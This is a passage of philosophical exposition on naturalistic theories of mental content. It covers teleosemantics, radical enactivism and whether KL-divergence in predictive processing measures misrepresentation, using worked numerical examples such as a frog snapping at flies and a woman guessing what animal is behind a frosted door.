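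Miłkowski's argument depends on treating a failure of function as falsity, but many things, such as a heart that stops pumping, can fail without being false. Miłkowski's answer is that indication is already a basic form of predication, since it ascribes a property to a thing, as a subject-predicate sentence does. A state with the function of indicating can then be false when it fails. But tree rings also indicate a tree's age, and few people would say that they ascribe an age to the tree. Hutto raised a similar worry in an online discussion of *Radicalizing enactivism*. If indication is only covariance, he could not see how adding selection would produce content. Buckner had argued in the same discussion that Dretske doesn't need content to exist before selection, only information that learning is sensitive to. Hutto conceded that the case against Dretske might need sharper arguments than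 the book had given.

Millikan's theory has a better answer to the comparison with hearts. The angle and duration of a honey bee's dance vary with the direction and distance of the food, so each dance corresponds to a particular place. When the watching bees fly to the wrong place, they do so because the dance did not match the food's location. Hearts do not have different beats that correspond to different places. Michael Rescorla and Tyler Burge, two other critics of teleosemantics, still deny that this kind of match amounts to accuracy or truth. Mann and Pain, following Millikan, answer that neither critic explains what more truth would require.

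### The frog

Philosophers usually test these theories on the frog. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, most of which are flies. Its visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue uses that signal. The mechanism exists because it fed earlier frogs, so a frog that snaps at an air-gun pellet has failed to do what snapping is for, even if every part of it worked as usual. Covariance between the signal and its causes would not be enough to establish that failure.

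Biological function does not obviously settle what the frog's signal is about. Earlier frogs caught things that were flies, food, and small dark moving things, so all three descriptions fit the history that led selection to favour the mechanism. If the signal is about flies, an edible beetle makes it false. If it is about food, the beetle makes it true and an inedible pellet makes it false. If it is about small dark moving things, both make it true, even though the pellet does not feed the frog.

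Teleosemanticists disagree about which content to choose. On Millikan's theory, the content is food, because the consumer's function is to feed the frog. Buckner thinks that more modest contents, close to what an animal can discriminate, look most promising for inflexible learners such as frogs. According to Buckner, Rowlands suggests that many such puzzles come from confusing the function of a part with the function of the whole animal. Cells in the eye might have the function of detecting specks, while the frog has the function of finding food. None of these proposals has ended the dispute, and according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, this indeterminacy is a leading reason people have come to think that naturalistic theories of content may be doomed.

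### Responding to a target and describing it

Hutto and Myin draw a more radical conclusion from such cases. They point out that explanations by selection are extensional, meaning they stay true when we replace one description with another that applies to the same things. If selection favoured frogs that caught flies, and those flies were the food in the pond, then selection favoured frogs that caught the food in the pond. Thoughts are not extensional. In an example from Mann and Pain, Fred is mildly interested to read that Mark Twain has died, but upset when he later hears that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died. Twain and Clemens were the same man, but Fred thought of him in two different ways.

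According to Hutto and Myin, biology cannot specify what a frog's signal represents its target as. Selection explains why frogs respond to flies, but it doesn't make the signal describe flies in a way that could be accurate or inaccurate. Hutto and Myin keep Millikan's account of how signals come to correspond to things, remove the truth conditions, and call the result teleosemiotics.

Mann and Pain reply that this conflates two demands on a theory of content. They accept that a contentful state must be capable of being true or false, but deny that it must present its target under one description rather than another. Like Millikan, they explain Fred's behaviour by supposing that he has two mental files for one man, one linked to the books and the other to the neighbour. The files are different vehicles with the same content, and Fred became upset only when the news reached the neighbour file.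 If that is enough to explain Fred's behaviour, a frog's signal could be true or false without describing the fly as anything in particular.

This works well for Twain and Clemens, because whatever is true of one is true of the other. The frog is harder because flies, food and small dark moving things are different sets, so choosing between them changes whether the signal is true when a pellet goes past. Mann and Pain count the signal as false when a shadow sets it off. That is right if the signal is about flies or food, but not if it is about small dark moving things and a shadow counts as one.

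Even so, indeterminacy does not show that the frog's signal has no content. The word "bald" is true of some men, false of others and unsettled for some in between, but it still has a meaning. The frog's signal is true on all three readings when a fly goes past. When a random nerve discharge produces the signal with nothing in view, the signal is false on all three. The readings differ only on cases such as beetles, pellets and shadows. So if function can supply correctness conditions, indeterminacy shows only that they are coarse.

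Dretske accepted a limit of this kind. Buckner explains that Dretske's correlations depend on natural laws, so they can separate properties that merely happened to go together in the past, but not properties that must go together, such as being a rabbit and being a set of undetached rabbit parts. Dretske thought it unreasonable to demand that a simple concept distinguish these, and Buckner says he has never seen a case in cognitive science where researchers needed one to do so. In *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, Hutto himself once advocated a modest biosemantic theory, on which biological function gives basic responses a nonconceptual content that has no truth conditions. By the definition he and Myin now use, that would not count as content.

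Hutto and Myin therefore need their other argument, that content is unnecessary for explaining what frogs do. Teleosemanticists and radical enactivists agree that the frog's signal normally corresponds to flies, that selection explains this, and that the frog goes hungry when the correspondence fails. Teleosemanticists also call the failure a falsehood. Mann and Pain worry that the dispute is then purely verbal, and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has asked whether Hutto and Myin would mind if scientists called these states "schmepresentations" instead. Hutto replied that the choice matters, because if teleosemantics succeeded, he and Myin would be wrong about which properties are involved in cognition. Coelho Mollo (2015) also thinks the dispute is more than verbal. He argues that cognitive science needs a kind of content that beliefs and desires need not involve, and that an account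 without room for it is too limited.

Which side is right seems to make little difference for the frog, but it matters more for the dog at the two cups. On Millikan's theory, the memory that sends the dog to the left cup is false because the food isn't there, and running there gets the dog food only if it is. This lets predictive processing theorists call some of the brain's states mistaken, but it does not show that the dog thinks of the food as a treat or as the thing its owner hid.

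Theories that base content on biological function have trouble with systematic errors. Mann and Pain discuss an example from the philosopher John Haugeland, in which birds avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow. A rare pattern of red and green stripes also triggers avoidance in every normal bird, generation after generation, although butterflies with that pattern are mostly safe to eat. Haugeland argued that the birds do not mistake the stripes for yellow, because only the normal operation of their detector could make yellow its target, and the detector normally responds to the stripes too. Millikan could still say that the birds are wrong about poison, but it is harder to see what she could say about a representation that was wrong every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, suggests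 that objects might have no colours, so that our colour experiences are always wrong in the same way, and argues that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for this. Such theories derive content from occasions when a state did its job, and if objects have no colours, there may have been no such occasions for colour experience.

### The double standard

If function cannot give basic minds correctness conditions, Hutto and Myin have to say where language got them. Miłkowski, who credits the objection to M. I. Harvey, thinks language is in no better position. Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages but denied that the definition worked for natural ones. We can state truth conditions for English one sentence at a time, as in "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Burge argues that scientists of early vision can also give partial accounts of the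 accuracy of simple perceptual states. Miłkowski concludes that Hutto and Myin must either accept content in basic minds or deny that anything is true or false, which would be self-defeating.

This argument moves too quickly from language to perception. We know that "Snow is white" could be false because we make claims with it and correct one another. We do not have the same kind of evidence about a frog's visual system, and radical enactivists can say that the accuracy conditions in vision science belong to the scientists' descriptions. But Miłkowski is right that language needs an explanation too. Hutto and Myin reply that they can draw on sciences of social life that their rivals ignore, but the strength of this reply depends on the explanation they give.

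Hutto and Myin trace the natural origins of content to public symbols and the practice of making claims, both made possible by evolved capacities for social learning. They borrow from the philosopher Huw Price the idea that people who use language in this way bind themselves to standards beyond themselves. On their account, a child comes to have contentful thoughts by mastering such practices.

The difficult step is from conformity to truth. Suppose a band of early humans has a call for snakes, and the others scold anyone who gives it when they see no snake. This social standard requires only agreement. If the whole band takes a twisted root for a snake, nobody objects, and by this standard nobody has made a mistake. Haugeland's birds raised the same problem. To make true or false claims, the band needs a standard by which all its members could be wrong together. Hutto and Myin recognise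 this but have not explained in detail how a group comes to have such a standard. They cannot simply appeal to function, because they have argued that function does not yield truth.

Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, makes a similar criticism from a position close to Hutto and Myin's. In their account, biological functions provide mechanisms by which people recognise one another and conform, and conforming lets them take part in practices that involve content. Heras-Escribano objects that they assume the move from directedness to content without explaining it. He proposes to fill the gap with ecological psychology, which studies how animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do, and with social norms that do not work by describing anything.

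Matteo Colombo argued that we can best explain central cases of people complying with social norms by positing neural representations. Hutto and Myin replied that he had shown only that such representations are possible, and that he had not faced the hard problem. In response, Colombo clarified the kind of neural representation he was defending in *Neural Representationalism, the Hard Problem of Content, and Vitiated Verdicts* (2014). Norm compliance is an awkward example for Hutto and Myin, because on their account people had to follow social norms before they had any contentful states. If following norms requires representations, their account of the origin of content is circular.

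### The break between basic and linguistic minds

Hutto and Myin use the word "kink" for the change that language brought. They hold that evolution was continuous, but that minds with language differ in kind from basic minds. Moyal-Sharrock's *From Deed to Word* (2019) rejects the kink. She notes that Hutto and Myin allow that other species might gain contentful thought if they mastered the right practices. If circumstances alone have prevented this, she sees no reason to regard human thought as more than a further extension of what other animals do. She follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in regarding language itself as a form of action, a skill that people master.

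Moyal-Sharrock also argues that misrepresentation is older than symbols. Small male fall field crickets make courtship calls that signal the body size of males in better condition. Apes hide food under their bodies and suppress the excited glances that would reveal it. Children who cannot yet talk force themselves to cry. She concludes that if content is whatever can be false, these animals and children already have it.

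The crickets are weak evidence for this, because a call can mislead a female when calls covary with size in most males but not in the one she hears. Hutto and Myin accept this kind of imperfect covariance. Apes are stronger evidence because their deceptions are more flexible. Hiding food shows that an ape can prevent others from finding it, but the dispute is over whether it also shows that the ape represents something falsely. Gradual development does not rule out a difference in kind. *Keeping cognition kinky*, a reply to her, defends the claim that full contentful thought needs a special kind of explanation, beyond a story about how earlier forms of cognition became more elaborate.

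The kink also causes trouble within a single adult. Carl Sachs, commenting on Hutto and Myin's proposal, recalls Mark Lance's objection to Sachs's own similar view. Lance compared the view to chessboxing, a sport in which players alternate between rounds of chess and boxing. Judging what we see does not feel like alternating between two activities. When a woman looks into a cup and judges that it is empty, her looking and judging seem to be parts of one act. If her seeing has no content, it can cause her to say that the cup is empty, but it is unclear how it could give her a reason to think so.

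## Whether KL-divergence measures misrepresentation

Millikan and Dretske look to an organism's history for a standard of error. Some predictive processing theorists think the theory's own mathematics contains one. If a large KL-divergence from the ideal Bayesian answer is a way of misrepresenting the world, then brain states can misrepresent it, and we can measure by how much. Kiefer and Hohwy's *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (2017) defends a proposal of this kind. Michael Kirchhoff and Ian Robertson reply that KL-divergence amounts to covariance, and that covariance is not content.

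### Divergence and free energy in one example

Suppose a woman looks at a frosted glass door with either a cat or a dog behind it. Her brain's generative model starts with a probability of 0.6 for a cat and 0.4 for a dog. Through the glass, either animal appears as a large shape or a small one. According to the model, a cat produces a large shape with probability 0.2, because cats sometimes press themselves against the glass, and a dog with probability 0.7. The woman sees a large shape.

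Bayes' rule multiplies each animal's starting probability by the probability of a large shape given that animal. That gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the cat and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for the dog. The two products add to 0.4, the model's overall probability for a large shape. Dividing each product by 0.4 gives 0.3 for the cat and 0.7 for the dog. Statisticians call the starting probabilities the prior and the revised ones the posterior.

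The recognition density, q, is the brain's current answer, and we can compare it with the posterior, p. The formula for KL-divergence is

D(q||p) = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over the possible causes s, here the cat and the dog. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. At the moment when the shape appears, q is still at the prior, so the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19 nats. Once the brain has updated q to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is zero. It can never be negative. It also depends on the order of the two distributions, because the formula weights each term by the first one. With the prior and posterior in reverse order, the result is about 0.18.

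A brain could not calculate this divergence directly. It would need to have the posterior already, and then it would have no reason to approximate it. With two animals the posterior takes one line of arithmetic, but a real scene has a huge number of possible combinations of causes, and Bayes' rule requires a sum over all of them. The usual way round the difficulty is to work with a different quantity, free energy. For a sensory input o, it is

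F = D(q(s)||p(s|o)) − ln p(o).

The second term, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which is high when the model gave the input a low probability. Free energy in this form is no easier to calculate than the divergence, but the formula is equivalent to F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o,s) ], where p(o,s) is the joint probability of the input and the cause. In the example, the joint probabilities are 0.12 and 0.28. We found each from the generative model with a single multiplication, without summing over all the causes.

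While the input stays the same, changing q doesn't change the surprise, so any change in q that lowers free energy lowers the divergence by the same amount. When the woman's brain updates q after the large shape appears, its free energy falls from 1.11 to 0.92 nats. This drop of 0.19 removes all of the divergence, and the remaining 0.92 is surprise. Kiefer and Hohwy write the same equation with the opposite sign, so that the brain maximises a quantity instead of minimising one. They regard reducing prediction error as one way of carrying out this procedure, assuming the probability distributions are bell curves.

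The small shape has a probability of 0.8 if the animal is a cat and 0.3 if it is a dog. The table gives the figures for both shapes, rounded to two places.

| Shape | Model's probability for it | Posterior (cat, dog) | Divergence before updating | Free energy before updating | Free energy after updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.19 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| Small | 0.60 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

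### Misrepresentation that a system can detect

On Kiefer and Hohwy's proposal, the recognition density misrepresents the world whenever its divergence from the posterior is greater than zero. In their example, the recognition density assigns the highest probability to the dog going for a walk, while the true posterior assigns the highest probability to the dog being in its pen.

Kiefer and Hohwy arrive at this measure after considering a simpler one. In 1983 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski suggested comparing the inputs a network predicts with the inputs its environment delivers. Kiefer and Hohwy object that two quite different models of the causes could predict the same inputs. For example, a model of the glass door could have only one kind of animal, which produces a large shape 40 per cent of the time. It would predict large shapes exactly as often as the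 woman's model does, but it wouldn't distinguish cats from dogs. The divergence between q and the posterior is better in this respect, because it concerns the causes and not only the inputs.

Kiefer and Hohwy also claim that this measure, unlike a comparison with the outside world, is accessible from the "animal's perspective" and can therefore guide learning. This is only partly right, because the brain has access to free energy, which is the sum of the divergence and the surprise. The woman's free energy is 0.62 nats before she updates on a small shape and 0.92 after she updates perfectly on a large one, so it is lower in the case where the inference is worse. The brain therefore can't determine from the level of free energy how far q is from the posterior. It can use changes in free energy while the input is fixed to improve q step by step. Learning may require nothing more, but this is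 less than access to the amount of misrepresentation.

A more serious limitation is that the posterior may itself be a poor guide to what is behind the door. Suppose the animal is a cat. Before updating, the woman's brain gave a cat a probability of 0.6. After updating, it gives a dog 0.7. The update reduced the divergence, the supposed measure of misrepresentation, from 0.19 to zero, but took the brain further from the truth.

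Kiefer and Hohwy know this, and they call the measure internal or relative. A divergence of zero guarantees only that q does not misrepresent the world as the generative model represents it. By a similar standard, a doctor reasons well if she reads a laboratory report correctly, even if her diagnosis is false because the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples. A theory of content needs to explain the false diagnosis as well as the good reasoning.

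### Misrepresentation of the facts

For this purpose Kiefer and Hohwy add an external measure, D(p(s|o)||c(s)), where c is the distribution determined by the actual causes in the environment, which an outside observer could in principle find out. Suppose the woman visits a friend who keeps several cats, and nine out of ten large shapes at the friend's door are cats. Her model still gives a cat a probability of 0.3. The internal measure is zero because her inference is correct given her model, but the external one is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03 nats, because the model doesn't fit this house.

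But the external measure also misses some mistakes. Kiefer and Hohwy explain that c specifies the statistics of natural scenes, which are facts about what tends to go with what. Suppose the woman is back home, where 30 per cent of the large shapes at her door really are cats. Her posterior then matches c exactly and both measures are zero, but she will still take a cat for a dog three out of ten times that a large shape appears there.

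Letting c describe the single occasion, with a probability of 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog, doesn't repair this, because the formula then divides 0.7 by 0 and the divergence is infinite. It would be infinite for any posterior that gave the dog a probability above 0, so a cautious guess and a wild one would count as equally bad. Reversing the order of the distributions gives a more sensible result, −ln 0.3, or about 1.2 nats, but that is not the measure they propose.

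Kiefer and Hohwy concede that even a very probable hypothesis will sometimes be false, and they describe both divergences as measures of average misrepresentation. They reasonably expect a model with the right structure to select false hypotheses only rarely. But an average rate of error presupposes individual errors, which they describe as cases where the brain has selected a hypothesis whose truth-conditions are not satisfied. This ordinary description takes for granted that the hypothesis has truth-conditions, and neither divergence explains how it got them.

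Their claim that the internal measure will probably track the external one over time is more plausible, since sensory input keeps correcting the model. An example from Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, shows how this might happen. You wake in the night and see a sinister figure in the corner of the room, then turn on the light and find a pile of clothes on a chair. In the dark, the hypothesis of a figure explained the input very well, so the internal measure could have been close to zero. The light produced new input that left the old recognition density far from the posterior, and the brain corrected it. If you had gone back to sleep without turning on the light, you would have been just as wrong, and the internal measure would never have revealed the error.

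### Kirchhoff and Robertson's argument

Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, argue against inferring content from this mathematics. Dołęga, Roelofs and Schlicht (2018), in their editors' *Introduction* to the journal issue containing the paper, describe them as arguing against one particular attempt to interpret predictive processing as involving representation. Kirchhoff and Robertson's wider purpose is to show that enactivists can accept the theory.

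Kirchhoff and Robertson oppose an inference that starts from the claim that KL-divergence is an accessible measure of misrepresentation. Only a state with content can misrepresent, so a measure of misrepresentation would also measure representational content. They accept that KL-divergence measures information but deny that this is enough for content, because KL-divergence measures relative entropy, which "can be shown to be the same as covariance" in a few further steps. Since facts about covariance do not entail facts about content, they conclude that there is no reason to regard KL-divergence as a measure of misrepresentation.

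The first step, from KL-divergence to relative entropy, only changes the name, and Kiefer and Hohwy use both names. The argument depends mainly on the later steps, from relative entropy to covariance. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists mutual information and generalised synchrony among the paper's keywords, which suggests how the argument might make those steps.

The most natural reconstruction of the argument starts from the fact that mutual information, the usual measure of covariance in Hutto and Myin's broad sense, is a KL-divergence. Generalised synchrony occurs when two systems influence each other until the state of one depends reliably on the state of the other. For example, in the seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam came to swing in step, though neither clock was right or wrong about the other.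 If a brain that reduces its free energy becomes coupled to its surroundings in a similar way, then its success in modelling the world would consist in covarying with it.

### Whether the divergence is covariance

The comparison with clocks is useful, but KL-divergence in general is not covariance. *Part I*, a set of lecture slides on information geometry, lists entropy and mutual information as special cases of KL-divergence. Mutual information is the KL-divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and what that distribution would be if the variables were independent. Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure instead compares the recognition density with the posterior.

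In the frosted door example, the woman's model gives a cat with a large shape a joint probability of 0.12, but the probability would be 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, if animal and shape were independent. The corresponding figures are 0.28 and 0.16 for a dog with a large shape, 0.48 and 0.36 for a cat with a small shape, and 0.12 and 0.24 for a dog with a small shape. Putting these four pairs into the formula gives a mutual information of about 0.13 nats. Mutual information and the divergence must be different quantities, because mutual information doesn't depend on q and stays at 0.13 while the woman's brain updates and the divergence falls from 0.19 to zero.

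Kirchhoff and Robertson might answer that the relevant covariance is between the animal and the brain's state, which does change, and not between the animal and the shape. But the divergence can differ even when the strength of this covariance is the same. Suppose a second brain has the same generative model but crossed wiring. Its recognition density gives a cat a probability of 0.8 when a large shape appears and 0.3 when a small one appears, so each value is the correct one for the other shape. This brain's states depend on the animals as strongly as the first brain's do, and the mutual information is again 0.13 nats. But its divergence is about 0.53 nats for a large shape and 0.58 for a small one, while the first brain's is zero for both.

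The two quantities are still connected. If the woman's model is accurate about how often cats and dogs turn up and what shapes they make, updating raises the logarithm of the probability she gives to the animal that is actually there by an average of 0.13 nats, which is the mutual information between animals and shapes. It doesn't raise it every time, as the cat with the large shape showed. A brain that always brings its divergence to zero therefore ends up covarying with the animals as closely as the shapes allow. The converse is false, because the crossed brain covaries with them just as closely and has a large divergence. Reducing divergence is thus a way of producing covariance, which is a weaker claim than Kirchhoff and Robertson's.

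But it would be enough against an earlier account of Hohwy's. In *The Predictive Mind* (2013), Hohwy drew on theories by Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher, according to which a state's content is roughly whatever shares the most mutual information with it, averaged over all conditions. Someone might see a dog in a field at night and take it for a sheep. In those conditions the state shares the most information with dogs in the dark, but on average it shares the most with sheep, so its content is "sheep" and it is wrong. On Hohwy's account, taking the dog for a sheep reduces prediction error at the time but undermines the long-term reduction of error, for instance by creating false expectations about where the sheep are.

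Here mutual information does determine content, and Hutto and Myin's argument applies directly. In *Chapter 8*, an online commentary on that part of the book, Kiefer (2014) argued instead that the bad consequences of taking a dog for a sheep explain why long-term prediction suffers, so mutual information plays no part in explaining the mistake. Kiefer also doubted whether the account covers a mistake that happens to cause no later prediction error. Hohwy replied by appealing to what would or might impair prediction, and mentioned Eliasmith's case of a mistake that the animal doesn't survive.

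Kiefer raised the further difficulty that every link in a causal chain adds noise, so a brain state will share more information with the retina than with the sheep, and most of all with neighbouring brain states. Hohwy answered that a state deep in the hierarchy may covary better with a slowly changing hidden cause, such as an animal that stays in view, than with rapidly changing activity at the senses. But he added that this works only if we put more emphasis on how the whole hierarchy describes the cause than on the causal relation alone. In their later joint paper, Kiefer and Hohwy treated covariation as a predictable effect of representation that helps us identify contents without constituting them. So Kirchhoff and Robertson are arguing that the new measure reduces to something Kiefer and Hohwy had already given up as a basis for content.

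### Whether the conclusion survives

Kirchhoff and Robertson can drop the identity, because they need only the claim that a KL-divergence can be large or small between things that have no content. For example, the letter frequencies in an English novel and a German one have a definite KL-divergence, which we could reduce by replacing words in the English novel. Yet neither set of frequencies is about the other, and neither is mistaken. The formula requires two distributions over the same possibilities, but neither has to be about anything.

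The divergence also doesn't depend on what the possibilities are. If we relabel the cat and the dog in the woman's model as rain and sunshine but keep the numbers the same, the divergence is still 0.19 nats before updating and zero after. So the size of the divergence isn't what makes her model about animals instead of weather. This argument is simpler than the one from covariance, and it doesn't rely on any disputed step.

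Wiese (2017), *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, makes a related point by distinguishing mathematical content from cognitive content. The mathematical content of a neural state might be a number, such as the mean of a probability distribution, and its cognitive content might be that there is a cat. Wiese argues that the general mathematical contents in predictive processing do not specifically constrain cognitive content. These mathematical contents are not relevantly different from those in Rick Grush's older theory, on which the brain runs emulators of the body and the environment. Wiese thinks that more detailed parts of predictive processing do impose constraints, including its particular formal models, its claims about the mechanisms underlying attention, and its hierarchy. So to find out what a brain state is about, we should look at these details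 as well as the general idea of one distribution approximating another.

A defender of the divergence could reply that it differs from a comparison of two novels because the recognition density has the job of approximating the posterior and can do it badly, whereas the English novel isn't supposed to be close to the German one. This does give us a standard that the brain can fail to meet, but failing at a job is not the same as being false. A heart that stops pumping fails at its job without misrepresenting anything. To show that a defective approximation is also false, we would already need to know that the posterior describes the world.

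Kiefer and Hohwy come close to saying this when they reply to Michael Anderson and Anthony Chemero, who accuse predictive processing theorists of confusing two senses of "prediction". A forecaster's prediction of rain has content, but when one population of neurons "predicts" another, its activity may only anticipate the other's. Kiefer and Hohwy answer that a neural prediction fits both descriptions, since it is a signal that arrives at a lower level of the hierarchy and also has content because of its place in the whole network. They add that a mismatch between levels is an error in the full sense only if both sides have content that can be true or false, just as two people can contradict each other only if both have said something.

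Kirchhoff and Robertson are right that KL-divergence alone does not show that a system misrepresents anything, which suggests that it cannot be what gives a system content. Kiefer and Hohwy can accept this. They use the divergence to measure how badly a system misrepresents, once something else has established that it represents. The dispute therefore depends on whether they have another way to establish that. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2020), in *A tale of two densities*, later went further and questioned how theorists had understood the generative model and the recognition density.

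### The reply from structural resemblance

Kiefer and Hohwy hold that content comes from structural resemblance. On their view, a generative model represents the environment because the relations among its parts match the causal relations among things in the world, and because the system uses this match to act. For example, a model may make barking more probable if there is a dog, and make a dog more or less probable depending on whether the setting is a farm or a city, in daylight or at dusk. It may also have a variable for the dog's owner, whose walks with the dog change where the barking comes from. The model should give new sounds more weight in estimating the dog's position when the owner is around, and less when the dog is in its pen.

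A part of this network has the content "dog" because of its connections with the parts for barks, farms and owners, though no single part resembles a dog. This is close to the idea that a word gets its meaning from the inferences it enters into. A model with the right structure will settle on the dog hypothesis mostly when there are dogs, so the part will normally covary with dogs. Kiefer and Hohwy could therefore say that Kirchhoff and Robertson's argument does not refute their account, because the argument concerns a relation between single states and single causes, while they place content in the relations among many states.

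On the structural account, the conditional probabilities connecting hypotheses make up a model's structure, so Kiefer and Hohwy think that the divergence between two models tracks the difference in their structure. But a model can match another's answer to one input by accident. Suppose a model starts with 0.3 for a cat and 0.7 for a dog and treats the shape as irrelevant. When a large shape appears, it gives the same posterior as the woman's model, so the divergence between them is zero. When a small shape appears, the woman's model moves to 0.8 for a cat and the other stays at 0.3. The difference in structure appears only if we compare the models over many inputs. Kiefer and Hohwy say they know of no single measure that combines the shape of a network with the strength of its connections, and they provisionally require a match in network shape before the divergence applies.

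They also apply the account to the disjunction problem, arguing that widening a state's content from "dog" to "dog or sheep" leads to more prediction error, because the wider content comes from a model that leaves out part of the world's structure. Suppose that dogs and sheep differ in size, so that a graph of their sizes has two peaks. A model with a single "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis would fit one bell curve to both peaks. It would give too much probability to sizes in between and predict its input less well in the long run, even if it did as well as a model with two hypotheses in poor light.

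This improves on covariance, which offered no reason to prefer one description of a state to another, but it has an odd result. We normally distinguish between someone who hasn't learned to tell dogs from sheep and someone who believes that a certain dog is a sheep, but Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that there is no deep difference between ignorance and misrepresentation of structure. Similarly, when the shape appears to the woman at the door, the divergence is 0.19 nats before her brain has had time to respond, so on their proposal she is already misrepresenting the world. It would be more natural to say that she hasn't yet taken the shape into account. In the discussion of Hohwy's book, Kiefer himself had worried that "misrepresentation" becomes too permissive a term if it covers every mismatch between what we expected and what we see.

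Kiefer and Hohwy also face the objection that talk of representation is a gloss on a process that we could explain without it. Nico Orlandi holds that the priors in a visual system are biases towards some percepts and away from others, not states with accuracy conditions. On this view, a pattern on the retina leads us to see a single contour because a single contour is its most likely cause in natural scenes. Kiefer and Hohwy reply that this explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't tell us how the brain comes to respond as if a contour were the most likely cause. They think that a model with the same structure as the environment explains this.

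Kiefer and Hohwy are right that something in the brain has to account for the response. But Orlandi accepts that the brain grows structures attuned to its surroundings, and disagrees only about whether these have accuracy conditions. Kiefer and Hohwy's appeal to machine learning has a similar weakness. They say it would be hard even to state what researchers achieved with unsupervised learning, in which networks learn without labelled examples, without saying that the networks learned useful representations. But they also say that a "representation" in that field is generally an internal state that carries information, most often about another layer of the same network. A researcher could use the word in that sense without supposing that any layer is true or false.

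Pain and Mann suggest adding Millikan's theory to the structural one. They accept that the hypotheses in a generative model get their content from resemblance, and treat the signals that pass between levels as messages from a producer to a consumer. On their account, predictions represent states of affairs outside the brain, and prediction errors represent the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts. This would give each error signal a content of its own, which a divergence between distributions doesn't provide. However, they set aside whether predictive processing involves representation at all, and offer the account to those who already think it does. The dispute over whether a signal that fails to do its job is therefore false also applies to their account.

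Kiefer and Hohwy raise another problem for a purely structural account. If a generative model represents only the possible world whose structure matches its own, it can never misrepresent, because it fits that world perfectly. Misrepresentation requires an independent target to compare the model with. They allow that this target may be imaginary, as when we daydream or plan a route through a fictional town, but they think that in perception it is the actual environment, to which the senses keep calibrating the model. The woman at the door is therefore mistaken only if the cat behind the glass is the target of her model. The recognition density, the posterior and the divergence between them would all be the same even if nothing were there.

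## Predictive processing described without content

A theorist who accepts the objections to neural content may keep the mathematics of predictive processing and stop saying that brain states are true or false. She must then explain what the brain is doing when it "predicts" a cat. Philosophers who have tried to do this disagree about how much else must be given up along with content. Some still hold that the brain has inner models, while others think that only scientists have models.

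### Getting into the guessing game

Clark thinks that a brain can learn to predict starting from very little. His example in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) is that knowing some grammar helps a listener predict the next word in a sentence, and trying to predict the next word is a good way to learn grammar, because the listener soon hears the actual word and can correct the guess. Clark calls this kind of learning "bootstrap heaven". Rao and Ballard's edge-detecting network suggests that it can work.

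Hutto (2018), in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, replies that the brain, considered realistically, would be in bootstrap hell. He asks how it could start guessing at all. Clark's listener already hears words and knows that someone is speaking, whereas a secluded brain has only its own changing activity. To guess that a cat caused some of this activity, it would already need a hypothesis about cats, or at least about something outside itself, and it can't have acquired its first hypothesis by testing hypotheses. If evolution supplied the first one, we need to explain how evolution produced something that could be false, which teleosemantics tries to do.

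This does not show that Clark's kind of learning is impossible. Rao and Ballard's network started with random weights, so a network can begin without hypotheses. But Clark still has to explain when the adjustments to the network's weights become guesses about the world, since the training procedure is the same for the last photograph as for the first. Someone who thinks they never become guesses can accept everything he says about the learning.

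Hutto takes roughly this position. Clark distinguishes people's conscious guessing from the automatic guessing in neural processing. Hutto proposes that only people make contentful predictions, and that brains have embodied expectations without content. Suppose a man going downstairs in the dark steps down at the bottom as if there were one more stair, and is jolted when his foot meets the floor too soon. If he had said that there was another stair, his statement would have been false, but on Hutto's view his leg was merely ready for a drop that didn't come.

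In a commentary that shares Hutto's title, Piekarski (2017) objects that a generative model with many levels does not allow this division between people's predictions and their brains' expectations. He draws on the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, who holds that the brain represents several possible actions at once, and that these compete across many regions until one region commits to an action strongly enough to bring the others with it. Piekarski thinks that lower-level predictions in such a system may depend on the content of higher-level ones, in which case the division would explain nothing.

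However, a process can depend on content without having any. A man who blushes at an insult might not have blushed if the words had meant something else, but his blush is neither true nor false. Hutto would also deny that the higher levels of the brain have content to pass on, since he attributes contentful predictions to the whole person. Piekarski concedes to Hutto that, although a representation of an action has conditions of satisfaction because the action may succeed or fail, this alone doesn't solve the hard problem.

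### Doing the same work without representations

In a joint paper included as a chapter of van Es's *Tools for Thought* (2021), Thomas van Es and Myin argue that proponents of predictive processing aren't entitled to posit representations and don't need to. Against views like Kiefer and Hohwy's, which treat a useful resemblance as a representation, they offer the example of a cardboard box on a countertop. The box stays put partly because its shape matches the countertop's, and it would slide off a convex one, but nobody thinks that the box represents the countertop.

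They also argue that it is circular to say both that a structure represents because the system uses it and that the system can use it because it represents. Their opponents could say instead that covariance or resemblance makes the structure useful, but then the fact that it is a representation would explain nothing further.

Van Es and Myin argue that the theory doesn't need representations, building on Orlandi's account of vision. On this account, evolution has shaped visual systems to respond to sharp changes in light as edges, their usual cause, without storing a rule that links the two. Learning within one lifetime can work the same way. A network learns to detect mines from sonar echoes by adjusting its connections, and a pigeon can stop pecking a key without following a rule.

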